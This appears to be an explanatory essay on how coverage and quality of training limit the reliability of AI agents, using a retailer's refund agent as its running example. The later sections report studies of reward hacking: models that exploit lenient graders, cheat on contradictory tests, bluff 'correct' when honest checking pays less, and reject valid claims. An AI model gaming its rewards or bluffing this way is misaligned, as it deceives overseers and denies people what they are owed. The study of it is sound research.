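Suppose the retailer sorts 2,000 past requests by kind and finds 60 kinds that appeared exactly once. The estimated chance that the next request is of a new kind is 60/2,000, or 3%. This estimate treats a request picked at random from the 2,000 as if it were the next to arrive. Its kind is missing from the other 1,999 only if it is one of the 60 that appeared once.

At 1,000 requests a week, 3% is about 30 requests. If the agent gets 60% of them right, as it does with unusual requests generally, they account for 12 of its 40 failures on unusual requests. With these numbers, the sampling error in the 3% is around half a percentage point, but two other problems could easily matter more than sampling error.

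First, the method assumes that new requests come from the same mix as the old ones, which could stop being true after a new product line or a change in the law. Second, the answer depends on how finely the retailer sorts its records. Hardly any requests will count as new if "damaged item" is a single kind, but many will if it is split by product. It is probably best to separate requests when they need different handling.

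The estimate also measures novelty against the retailer's records rather than the model's training data. A request that is new to this shop may be common in other shops' policies and complaints, and a routine request may depend on a screen in the shop's own software that no training environment contained. The 3% is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the share of requests that training missed. Most developers of commercial models don't publish their training data in enough detail for a customer to check.

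### The bound on errors about rare facts

The same count of things seen once appears in a theorem about hallucinations, the plausible falsehoods that language models sometimes state as fact. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, consider arbitrary facts, such as what somebody ate for lunch last Tuesday, which no rule would allow a reader to work out. Let M be the share of n training facts that appear exactly once. Under the theorem's assumptions, with at least 99% probability over the training data,

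hallucination rate ≥ M − miscalibration − 300 × (number of facts / number of possible falsehoods) − 7/√n.

M is the Good–Turing estimate of the probability that the next fact is missing from the training data. The theorem assumes a calibrated model, meaning one that generates statements about as often as they occur in real text. Such a model must therefore assign a total probability of roughly M to statements missing from its training data. Because it cannot distinguish the true ones from the far more numerous false ones, most of that probability goes to false statements. This happens even if the training data contain no errors.

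*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a calibrated base model should get roughly 20% or more wrong. The exact bound subtracts 2/364 to account for the 364 possible wrong dates and (35 + 6 ln n)/√n for sampling error, where n is the number of training examples. With 100 million examples, the minimum error rate is about 18%. With 10,000, the subtracted terms exceed 20%, so the bound doesn't guarantee any errors.

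The bound applies only to a narrow set of errors, which a model can avoid by declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which have been pre-trained but not trained further. Later training can change a model's calibration and may also reward guessing. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) describes deliberately miscalibrating a model to concentrate probability on well-learned facts, which reduces hallucination.

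The bound also doesn't apply to facts that follow from a rule. The price of order 4471 is arbitrary and absent from training, but the refund agent can look it up. If half the order is lost, the agent can work out the refund from the policy and some arithmetic, so Kalai and Vempala's argument gives no statistical reason why it must get the amount wrong. Extending their result from birthdays to workplace tasks in general would require evidence that agents fail to learn the rules.

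### The argument that training gaps limit reliability

The case for a ceiling on the reliability of deployed agents has four premises.

| Premise | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| 1. An agent's success depends on training on similar tasks. | Agents succeed as often on tasks known to be absent from training as on familiar tasks of equal difficulty. |
| 2. Live work keeps producing dissimilar tasks. | Comparisons of live work with known training data find that the share of dissimilar tasks falls almost to zero and stays there as the work changes. |
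| 3. Agents cannot dependably tell which tasks these are. | Agents' confidence, or another signal they give, picks out nearly all the unfamiliar tasks they will get wrong, without also flagging most of those they will get right. |
| 4. Surrounding checks cannot repair errors they do not detect. | A workflow reliably corrects errors that nobody and nothing in it has detected, for instance by outvoting one bad attempt with several good ones. |

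A simple formula connects them. Let u be the share of live tasks that are unfamiliar, s the agent's success rate on those tasks, and d the share of its failures on them that the agent or a check catches and someone puts right. Even if the agent handles every familiar task perfectly, its overall success rate can't exceed

1 − u(1 − s)(1 − d).

With u = 3%, s = 60% and no failures caught, the ceiling is 98.8%. If checks catch half the failures (d = 50%), it rises to 99.4%. The argument fails if u is close to zero or if either s or d is close to 100%, because the ceiling is then too high to matter, even if all the premises are true in some weak sense. Premise 4 is close to a truism, and how much it matters in practice depends on how many errors the checks miss. Tests of agents on unfamiliar work, of their confidence and of the checks around them give evidence about s and d. The second premise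 concerns u.

### Whether live work keeps producing unfamiliar tasks

Direct evidence is limited. Liu and colleagues state that developers train agents on a narrow set of environments and deploy them far more widely, and they cite studies in which agents with strong benchmark scores did much worse at office work. Narrow training could explain that gap, but so could longer tasks or vaguer instructions. Liu and colleagues don't measure how often live tasks differ from training tasks, and there seems to be no published figure for any major commercial agent. Measuring this would require access to both the training data and the customers' records.

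Indirect support comes from the way kinds of task are distributed. Kalai and Vempala note that in many collections a constant fraction of the distinct entities appear exactly once, however large the collection grows. More data can still reduce the unseen share of requests, because the Good–Turing estimate of that share divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of requests, not by the number of kinds.

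Suppose the number of distinct kinds grows as the square root of the number of requests, and that half of all kinds have appeared once:

| Requests on record | Distinct kinds | Kinds seen once | Estimated unseen share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 120 | 60 | 3% |
| 200,000 | 1,200 | 600 | 0.3% |

A hundred times more data cuts the unseen share to a tenth. If the number of kinds grows faster, as the 0.8 power of the number of requests, the same increase in data only cuts the share from 3% to about 1.2%. The most common reply to the second premise is that broader training will shrink the unseen share, and this is correct for a stable mix of work. However, the share falls more and more slowly, at a rate that depends on how many rare kinds there are.

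The reply is weaker where developers can't sample the work at all. Training on a hundred other shops won't include this retailer's in-house software, and most workplace applications don't meet the conditions for a self-contained practice copy. The work also changes after training ends. The retailer introduces new products and policies, and if the agent does well, its managers will probably give it jobs they used to keep for staff. Each change can raise u again until the next round of training. But a model that has learned to apply written rules may need no new training for a new policy.

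So some unfamiliar work will almost certainly persist, but its share could range from negligible to large. If only 0.3% of the refund desk's requests were of kinds training had missed, and the agent got 60% of them right, the ceiling would be 99.88%. That is well above the 98% it achieves on routine requests, so the retailer would do better to work on mistakes in routine requests. A general-purpose assistant that meets different software in every company probably faces a much larger share of unfamiliar work, u, and the second premise matters far more there.

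## How far training in one environment helps in another

If deployed agents keep encountering unfamiliar work, their maximum reliability depends on s, their success rate on that work. Outside researchers can't easily study s in commercial models, because they don't know what the training left out. Instead, they train a small open model with RL in one environment and test it in others. The model may have seen material related to all of these environments in pre-training, but the researchers know exactly which one they used for RL.

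### Training in one environment and testing in five

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, using two Qwen2.5 models, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, and five text-based environments. In WebShop the agent looks for a product that matches a description, and in SearchQA it answers questions using a search engine. In TextCraft it crafts Minecraft items, in ALFWorld it does household chores, and in BabyAI it finds and moves objects in a grid world.

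The team trained a separate copy of each model in each environment, then gave every copy eight attempts at each test task in all five environments. The table shows the 7B model's average scores out of 100. Bold marks the environment where the copy trained.

| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of the five | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
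| WebShop | **86.5** | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | **46.1** | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | **80.9** | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | **92.0** | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | **88.8** |

The 7B model gained an average of 41 points in the environment where it trained (65 in ALFWorld) and 3.4 points in the other environments. The 3B model's averages were 51 and 3.3. Most of the small gain in other environments came from tests in BabyAI, where the 7B model already scored 67 before training. Without those tests, the average gain in other environments falls to 1.7 points.

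Training carried over well to new, harder tasks in the same environment, but poorly to new interfaces and domains. Training the 7B model only on WebShop's easier tasks raised its score on the harder ones from 17.4 to 77.5. For a refund agent of this size, a first claim for a missing part would probably resemble a harder WebShop task, while a move to insurance claims would be more like going from WebShop to ALFWorld.

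These results support the first premise of the ceiling argument, that success depends on training on similar tasks. On the ALFWorld test tasks, the copy trained in ALFWorld scored 92.0, and the copies trained in other environments scored between 16.8 and 31.5. All the copies faced the same tasks, so a difference in difficulty can't explain the gap.

### Habits that help and habits that harm

The 7B model's largest gain between environments came from training on SearchQA, which raised its WebShop score by 18 points. Xi and colleagues compared recordings of the agents to find out why. Before training, the model pasted the whole product description into the shop's search box and struggled to find the relevant details in the long pages that came back. After SearchQA training, it searched for the key details and chose the right product.

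Training on BabyAI cut the model's WebShop score from 28.6 to 10.3. Unlike WebShop, BabyAI lists the valid actions at every step. Xi and colleagues think the model came to depend on the list and planned less well without it. Training on a practice copy of a retailer's software could do similar harm if the copy listed the permitted refund actions at each step and the live software did not.

This explanation is plausible but doesn't fit all the results. TextCraft and ALFWorld don't list valid actions either, yet the 7B model's scores there rose slightly after BabyAI training. The 3B model even improved in WebShop, from 15.3 to 28.4, although its ALFWorld score fell from 13.2 to 4.5. Retraining the models in BabyAI without the list of valid actions would be a more direct test.

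Agents also failed in different ways in new environments. The team used a language model, GPT-5-mini, to sort the failures into eight types. In WebShop, 4.3% of failures by agents trained there involved contradictions or forgetting, such as repeating a completed step, compared with 21.9% for agents trained elsewhere. In SearchQA, however, agents guessed or made up answers about equally often whether they had trained there (23.8% of failures) or not (21.2%). The retailer therefore can't assume that checks designed for failures on routine requests will work for failures on unusual ones.

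### Adding a second environment

Xi and colleagues also trained the 7B model in one environment and then in another, for all 20 ordered pairs. The model forgot little, as its score in the first environment fell by 2 points on average and 9 at most after the second round of training. The team concludes that the model generally did at least as well in the second environment as a copy trained only there. The scores are slightly less favourable, with the model beating that copy in 5 of the 20 pairs and scoring 2.3 points lower on average.

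Training in two environments was hardly better than training in one as preparation for a new environment. Xi and colleagues' scores imply an average gain of 3.8 points in the three environments that each pair left out, compared with 3.4 points after training in a single environment. The order of training sometimes made a large difference. The model scored 40.6 in TextCraft after training in BabyAI and then SearchQA, but 25.0 after training in the reverse order. Xi and colleagues suggest that it helps to start with the environment that gives more feedback.

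Training in all five environments one after another worked about as well as training on a random mixture of their tasks. A developer can therefore add a new practice environment to a model's training without starting over. At this scale, though, training in a new environment mostly improves the agent's work there.

### Which environments prepare an agent best

Liu and colleagues at Meta looked for properties of a training environment that predict how well a model does in other environments. They used reinforcement learning to train Llama 3.1 8B in WebShop, ALFWorld, SciWorld and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing a box to a target, with three runs per condition. In 16 of 18 comparisons, the model scored lower in an environment it hadn't trained in than it had before this training.

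This study may have found losses where Xi and colleagues found small gains because of its starting models. One had just learned WebShop in a short RL run, and the other had just trained on recordings from three of the environments, so both had new skills that further training could weaken. In this study, an environment that "generalises" well is mostly one where training lowers performance in other environments by less.

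Liu and colleagues found that two properties went together with smaller losses: the amount of information the agent has to read at each step and the difficulty of planning. They measured information in characters and difficulty by the average number of steps per attempt, counting every failure as 50 steps. The ranking below is for the models that had trained on the recordings.

| Training environment | Characters per observation | Steps per attempt | Rank for results elsewhere |
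|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | 1 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | 2 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | 3 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | 4 |

Realism did not predict the ranking. ALFWorld's household chores resemble SciWorld's laboratory tasks much more than Sokoban's abstract puzzles do, but the model's SciWorld score fell from 18.0 to 10.0 after ALFWorld training and only to 13.0 after Sokoban training.

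That comparison is weaker than it looks, because the model had learned less in Sokoban (a gain of 36 points) than in ALFWorld (61 points). When the team trained it in Sokoban for twice as long, it gained 68 points there, but its SciWorld score fell to 9.7, about the same as after ALFWorld training. It still scored higher in WebShop than the ALFWorld-trained model, at 36.9 compared with 30.5. With only four environments, many other properties could fit the ranking equally well, and Liu and colleagues call this evidence indicative rather than conclusive.

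They then changed one of the properties directly by adding irrelevant details, such as the colour of a wall, to what the agent read in half of the training attempts. The task stayed the same. After WebShop training with these details, the model that had trained on the recordings scored 25.8 instead of 17.0 in ALFWorld, 11.8 instead of 9.0 in Sokoban, and 15.5 instead of 13.8 in SciWorld. Across all 15 comparisons, the score rose in 11, fell in 3 and stayed the same in 1. Scores in the training environment fell by at most 4 points.

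This is better evidence than the ranking, because only the added text differed. The model may have learned to ignore distractions, so the result doesn't show that long observations are themselves useful. Either way, a developer could easily add old orders and advertising banners to the screens of a practice shop without writing new tasks.

Step-by-step reasoning also made a large difference. After training in ALFWorld, the same model scored 30.5 in WebShop if it had been trained to write out its reasoning before each action, compared with 1.0 if it had not. In ALFWorld itself, the other starting model did slightly better without reasoning (77.0) than with it (73.0), so a developer who tests only in the training environment could drop the reasoning without noticing the harm to performance elsewhere.

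### Mid-training protects the environments it includes

Comparing the two starting models also shows how earlier training affects what a model loses in later RL. Before RL, one had supervised training on recordings from WebShop, ALFWorld and SciWorld, but none from Sokoban. Liu and colleagues treat this supervised training as a form of mid-training.

| RL in | Tested in | In the recordings? | Score before and after RL, without recordings | Score before and after RL, with recordings |
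|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | WebShop | Yes | 34.4 → 15.0 | 38.3 → 34.0 |
| Sokoban | ALFWorld | Yes | 25.8 → 20.5 | 21.9 → 20.0 |
| ALFWorld | WebShop | Yes | 34.4 → 15.2 | 38.3 → 30.5 |
| WebShop | ALFWorld | Yes | 25.8 → 10.8 | 21.9 → 17.0 |
| ALFWorld | Sokoban | No | 12.5 → 14.0 | 14.1 → 9.8 |
| WebShop | Sokoban | No | 12.5 → 12.8 | 14.1 → 9.0 |

The model lost much less of its ability in an environment during later RL if the recordings had covered that environment. The WebShop and ALFWorld recordings were the model's own attempts, including the failed ones. Exposure to how an environment responds may therefore be enough to protect a skill.

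In Sokoban, which the recordings left out, the model became more vulnerable to harm from later RL. Adding a lot of mid-training on online shopping may therefore lower an agent's success rate on tasks the added data don't cover. The evidence for this harm is much weaker than the evidence for the protection, because it comes from one environment and from differences of a few points.

### Whether RL adds abilities or sharpens existing ones

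Researchers also disagree about whether RL can teach a model something it couldn't do at all. Some think RL mostly makes a model dependable at things it already did occasionally, while others think it also creates new abilities. Comparing pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, before and after training can help to separate these effects. If a model solves a problem in 2% of attempts, its pass@256 is already 99%. RL that raises the rate to 90% greatly improves pass@1 but can hardly improve pass@256. A large rise in pass@256 would mean that the model now solves problems it had almost never solved before.

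*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The figures below are for Qwen2.5-7B on a set of competition mathematics problems.

| RL steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
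| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

RL made the model far more likely to succeed on the first attempt, but the trained model solved slightly fewer problems than the base model in 256 attempts. On 30 problems from a US mathematics competition, the base model solved 23 given many attempts. An RL-trained version of it solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base model's results. Yue and colleagues read its reasoning on 25 school-level problems that it rarely solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them.

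This result is unsurprising, because RL can't reinforce solutions the model never produces. The model may also stop producing some rare correct solutions as it concentrates on the approaches it uses most, according to *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026).

**Agents.** Yue and colleagues suggested that training on many rounds of interaction might escape the limit. Oh, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training*, tested agents by comparing 14 base models with their publicly released post-trained versions on three benchmarks. (Post-training covers the stages after pre-training and mid-training, including SFT and RL.) The post-trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models often overtook them as the number of attempts grew. For the 31-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4, 128 attempts at each WebShop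 task gave these results:

| Result over 128 attempts | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Always solved | 0.0% | 26.0% |
| Sometimes solved | 87.6% | 30.0% |
| Never solved | 12.4% | 44.0% |

The base model resembles agent B from the earlier comparison, and post-training moved it towards agent A. The retailer would prefer the post-trained model because it is more likely to be right the first time. But there would also be more requests that the model never gets right, however many times it retries.

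The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of RL, because the developers used several kinds of post-training and haven't fully disclosed their recipes. Oh and colleagues also gave the base models a specially designed harness and turned off the post-trained models' reasoning mode in the main tests. But they found the same pattern in their own RL runs. In Sokoban, standard RL raised a 7B model's pass@1 from 20.7% to 36.5% and lowered its pass@128 from 76.6% to 55.3%. When the team varied the randomness of the attempts during training, using more for tasks the model kept failing, pass@1 rose to 39.1% and pass@128 fell only to 72.5%. Much of the loss therefore came from how the model explored during training, and developers can reduce it.

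There is some evidence that RL adds abilities. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes a family of programming puzzles that a 4-billion-parameter model never solved in 128 attempts each. After RL in several stages, the model solved all of the test puzzles. The paper also cites work on prolonged RL, which runs for many more steps on a wide variety of tasks. That work found gains on puzzles where the base model did poorly. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account of ordinary RL, reports no such gain. Given 64 attempts at each of 30 problems, the base model solved 20 and the RL-trained model solved 19. The account leaves open whether a prolonged run would have done better.

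Zhai and Shao found a small advantage for RL-trained agents. On 100 questions where one search depended on the result of another, their RL-trained 7B model answered 81 within 64 attempts each and the base model answered 77, with five questions gained and one lost. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about 22% of the time. Their comparison with supervised training on the same 200 problems is more convincing. The RL-trained model solved nine questions that the supervised model didn't, and missed only one that the supervised model solved.

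*KARL* (2026) reports results for a much larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, with about 106 billion parameters. After three rounds of RL on search tasks, the model's best score in two attempts exceeded the base model's best in sixteen. That is a large practical gain, but sixteen attempts are too few to settle the dispute, because base models in the mathematics experiments often needed tens or hundreds of attempts to catch up.

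As of 2026, researchers mostly ask when RL adds abilities, not whether it can. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) defines eliciting an ability as making behaviour within the model's practical reach more reliable, and creating one as extending that reach. By this definition, whether RL creates an ability depends on the model, the training and how many attempts count as practical.

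Qu's experiments show that RL may need only a few successes to start from. Of the three small models that had mastered each step but never combined them correctly in tests, two gained nothing from RL. The third, Gemma-3-1B, reached an average success rate of 48%. Before RL, it had solved only 6 of the 2,000 training problems, with 64 attempts at each. After Qu showed one of the other two models 100 worked examples of combining the steps, its success rate rose to 6%, and RL then raised it to 45%.

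Ordinary RL on a narrow set of tasks therefore seems mainly to sharpen a model, while staged or prolonged training can teach it to solve problems it almost never solved before. Sharpening is also valuable for reliability. If the base model handles a type of refund correctly in 2% of attempts, raising that to 95% gives the retailer what it needs. But sharpening can't help with requests that the model almost never gets right.

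### Training in hundreds of environments

The experiments with one or two environments may understate what much broader training can do. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) explains why more tasks in the same environment are no substitute. Let V(E) be an agent's average reward in environment E. Practice in a single environment E₀ improves V(E₀), but a general agent needs a high value of

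J = the average of V(E) over the environments it may meet.

An agent gets practice at working out unfamiliar rules, such as the gift rule, by training in hundreds of shops rather than by processing a million refunds in one.

*Agent-World* (2026) tests this idea more widely than other recent studies. The average score across four agent benchmarks rose from 18.4% with no training environments to 38.5% with 1,978. Web search improved most, from 7.0% to 47.0%, and the airline tasks of τ²-Bench improved steadily too. The largest gains came between 10 and 500 environments, with smaller gains from 500 to 1,978.

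*EnvFactory* (2026) reports that three models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters got better at unseen tool-use tasks as the number of training environments rose from 50 to 75 and then to 85. It describes the smaller gain from the last step as a sign of diminishing returns, but that step added only 10 environments, versus 25 in the step before.

Adding environments usually adds training tasks too, so the gains may not all come from variety. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) reports a comparison that partly separates the two effects. An 8B model trained on 20,000 artificial programming problems from four environments did better on mathematics than one trained on 25,000 real contest problems. More data can't explain this result, but the difference in the kind of problem might.

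The choice of environments matters too. *EnvHarness* (2026) gave a coding agent equal numbers of environments from three sources. The agent did best with those designed around its current weaknesses, and had lower success rates with unmodified benchmark environments (52.1%) and automatically generated ones (50.4%). It learned by writing down skills and looking them up later, not through RL, so the advantage may differ when training changes a model's weights.

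For the refund agent, these results suggest that practice in several hundred varied shops could raise s considerably, even if none of them used the retailer's software. The first premise still holds, however, because after training in nearly 2,000 environments, the *Agent-World* model still failed most of the benchmark tasks on average.

### Whether the findings apply to frontier models

Most of these experiments used models of 1 to 8 billion parameters and fairly short training runs. Frontier developers use much larger models and can train on far more environments, so 3.4 points is probably a poor estimate of how much their training transfers. *EnvScaler* (2026) reports that smaller models were worse at applying what they learned from RL to unseen environments. K2-Horizon's largest model, which is much closer to frontier scale, gained 8 points on Terminal-Bench from RL that included no related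 tasks.

A larger model won't necessarily transfer better if its training is equally narrow. In Xi and colleagues' study, the 3B and 7B models had almost the same average gain in new environments. Oh and colleagues found that sharpening hurt larger models more. In WebShop, the 31B Gemma 4 base model overtook its post-trained version after about three attempts, whereas the 4B base model hadn't caught up after 128.

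No developer seems to have published an experiment that withheld a known set of environments from a frontier model's training and then tested the model on them. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% on the novel environments of ARC-AGI-3 would be very surprising if frontier models transferred skills as poorly as a 7B model does. But the score could reflect general skill, practice on similar games, or both, and a retailer's refund software may be much less similar to the model's training than a new game is.

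## Errors and bad incentives in the training itself

Training quality, as distinct from coverage, is how correct the examples, environments and rewards were. If a developer trains the refund model on 5,000 orders in which one of two parcels was lost, and a bug in the grader marks a refund of the whole order as correct, the model will get nearly all of these requests wrong even though training covers them thoroughly.

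The ceiling formula, 1 − u(1 − s)(1 − d), counts every familiar task as a success, so it leaves out training quality. If bad training makes the agent fail on a share e of familiar tasks, and nobody catches those failures, the ceiling drops by a further (1 − u)e. With u = 3% and e = 2%, the further drop is 1.9 percentage points, compared with the 1.2 points lost to unfamiliar tasks in the earlier example.

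### How a wrong grade changes what the model learns

A grader can reject correct work (a false negative) or accept wrong work (a false positive). In the earlier group of four attempts at a refund, one attempt is correct. If the grader rejects it, all four score 0 and the model learns nothing from them. If the grader accepts the correct attempt and one of the wrong ones, both get a value of +1, so training reinforces the mistake as strongly as the correct attempt. If it rejects the correct attempt and accepts a wrong one, the wrong one gets +1.73 and the correct one gets −0.58.

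Random errors partly cancel out over many attempts. If a grader accepts wrong work with probability f and rejects correct work with probability g, correct attempts score higher on average by

J = 1 − f − g.

A grader that accepts 10% of wrong refunds and rejects 20% of correct ones has J = 0.7, where J is the acceptance rate for correct answers minus the acceptance rate for wrong ones. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) models these grading errors and finds that they mainly slow learning as long as J is positive. When J is zero, the grades carry no information about which answers are correct. When J is negative, the grader accepts wrong answers at a higher rate than correct ones.

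Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on short Python problems and randomly inverted the test results for whole groups of attempts. Inverting up to 20% of groups lowered the score by less than one point on average, though this result is uncertain because the 95% interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Inverting 30% lowered the score by two points, and performance dropped substantially at 40% and above. Inverting a group reverses its learning signal, so with 20% inverted, the average signal keeps its direction and 60% of its strength (1 − 2 × 0.2).

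This noise was also easier to tolerate than a wrong answer key, because a fresh random draw decided each time whether to invert the grades. A task graded wrongly once would probably get correct grades the next time, whereas a wrong answer key gives the same wrong grade every time. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, replaced correct answers to mathematics problems with wrong ones that a model had produced. Accuracy fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the answers were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. Zhu and Kang also checked 600 database-query tasks by hand and found errors in 372. Five models trained on the uncorrected tasks were 5–12% less accurate than the same models trained on the corrected ones.

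In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies and concluded that the kind of grading error matters more than how often it occurs. The effect also depends on the model. In one experiment they cite, a Qwen model scored 72% after training with the rewards flipped on 40% of questions, compared with 76% without flips, while a Llama model of similar size collapsed when 30% were flipped. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that models tolerate bad rewards best on tasks they are already good at, so grading errors probably do the most harm on the tasks that training covers least.

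### Graders that reject correct work

The best evidence on agents comes from *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers audited SWE-Gym, a public collection of training tasks in which an agent reads a bug report, changes the code and earns the reward if hidden tests pass. SWE-Gym's makers had checked only that the original programmer's fix passes. The researchers had two language models judge each test requirement, then write a different but reasonable fix and run the tests on it. Of the 2,001 tasks they judged, 55% had a test that rejected correct fixes.

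One bug report, for example, called for a warning about an outdated feature but didn't specify the wording, and the test accepted only the original programmer's exact sentence. In one group of eight attempts, all added a warning. The two that passed had reproduced that sentence, and four others failed only because they hadn't, so training rewarded the model for guessing the wording.

These errors also make training coverage look worse than it is. In the sample of original tasks that the team used for training, 74% of the tasks the model never solved had a faulty test, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. Adding one sentence to one task's description raised the model's successes from zero to seven out of eight attempts. A developer who saw only the first result would have concluded that the training had a gap and might have paid for more examples.

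The team then trained a 9-billion-parameter model on different sets of 512 tasks. The scores are percentages of held-out tasks solved, averaged over three runs.

| Training tasks | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 57.2 | 53.8 |
| Original | 60.2 | 53.5 |
| Original, with never-solved tasks replaced | 61.3 | 51.4 |
| Audited | 62.6 | 56.2 |

Replacing the tasks a model never solves, a common shortcut to cleaner data, didn't help on average here. Those tasks were already mostly harmless, because the model learns nothing from a group of identical scores. The filter kept the damaging tasks, which were the faulty ones the model sometimes passed. Auditing the tasks had a modest advantage. The gains from individual runs on audited and original tasks overlapped on each benchmark, but averaged over both benchmarks, every audited run gained more than every run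 on the original tasks.

### Rewards that a shortcut can satisfy

Grading errors are more dangerous when the model can learn to cause them. If a program can pass the visible tests without solving the problem, RL will still reinforce it. These errors become more frequent as the model gets better at triggering them, while random errors occur at a constant rate.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, using arithmetic problems and a grader that accepted any answer containing a chosen word. Accuracy stalled at 64.3% with one word. With another, it fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct grader, according to Gupta and Joshi. In the first case, the model mostly kept its normal reasoning and added the word. In the second, it started writing code and making up the output, a habit that went with the word. The grader's initial error rate didn't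 predict the outcome, and training could collapse even when that rate was very low.

RL can reinforce a shortcut only after a model has tried it, and demonstrations can introduce the model to it. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which six models first trained on recorded demonstrations, 1.2% of which contained a shortcut. Two of the six began using it within 100 steps of RL, and their real success rate collapsed. Two of the eight models that trained without the recordings also found the shortcut, but their real success rate levelled off.

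How such models behave on later tasks matters more for deployment. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) describes training an open OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b, in coding environments with exploitable graders, then giving it new tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so that it could pass them only by cheating. Some versions had first received "character training", meant to instil good values, but this did not prevent the cheating.

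Lenient graders don't always cause this. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports that naturally weak program tests didn't measurably reduce average accuracy, although close to half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs. Zhang and colleagues found that about a quarter of the fixes that passed their audited tasks were wrong. Adding tests that caught a quarter of these wrong fixes made no detectable difference to the trained model's scores. However, the benchmarks used for scoring also accept wrong fixes, so the scores couldn't have shown whether the model was writing fewer of them.

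### When an unchecked answer pays better

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, worked out when a shortcut becomes the better-paid option. In one of their tasks, a model judges whether a program is correct. The answer "correct" earns b with no check. The answer "buggy" earns r, but only if the model supplies an input on which the program fails, which it manages with probability p. On a buggy program, bluffing always pays b and an honest attempt pays pr on average, so honesty should win when

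pr / b > 1.

The same thing could happen at the refund desk. Suppose a practice environment gives a reward of 1 for a correct refund and 0.8 for closing a claim as ineligible, and the grader can't check whether the claim was ineligible. If the model gets 70% of valid claims right, attempting a refund on them gives an average reward of 0.7. Closing them gives 0.8, so RL will teach the model to reject valid claims.

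Bottman and Oblomkov tested the rule on logic puzzles, program checking and school mathematics. No run with a ratio above 1 ended with honesty collapsed, but runs below 1 generally did, except for some just under 1 where p improved in time. In one logic task with a ratio of 0.92, the model's share of honest answers on new puzzles fell to 4–15% during training and recovered to at most 47%. Starting with a large reward for honest attempts, then lowering it to the same level, kept the model at least 67% honest. Too large a reward caused the opposite error, with two code models calling about half of the correct programs buggy at a ratio of 3.

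In a simpler version of the puzzles, the researchers could still read the true answer from the internal activity of models that had learned to bluff. Those models had not lost the relevant knowledge, so training them on more examples of the same kind with the same rewards would presumably not have helped.

### Scoring that pays for guessing

Most benchmarks give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that this teaches models to bluff. A model with probability p of being right scores p on average by guessing and 0 by abstaining, so guessing is better whenever p is above zero.

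A penalty for errors changes the calculation. If a wrong answer costs L, answering earns p − (1 − p)L on average, which is positive only when p > L/(1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of t, the scorer sets

L = t / (1 − t).

For t = 75%, the penalty is 3. A model with 80% confidence has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 and should answer, while one with 60% confidence has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 and should abstain. The refund agent abstains by escalating the request to a person. At t = 90%, the penalty is 9, and an agent that gets 60% of unusual requests right should escalate all of them unless it can tell which ones it will get right.

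One proposal is to state the penalty for wrong answers in the question, so that a model can guess when the penalty is low and abstain when it is high. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested how scoring affects the appeal of a safeguard in which a model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. On 4,326 factual questions, the safeguard cut Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61%, so a developer optimizing for accuracy would reject it. With a stated penalty of 1 for wrong answers, the safeguard raised the model's score from 0.46 to 0.55. Three other frontier models showed the same pattern.

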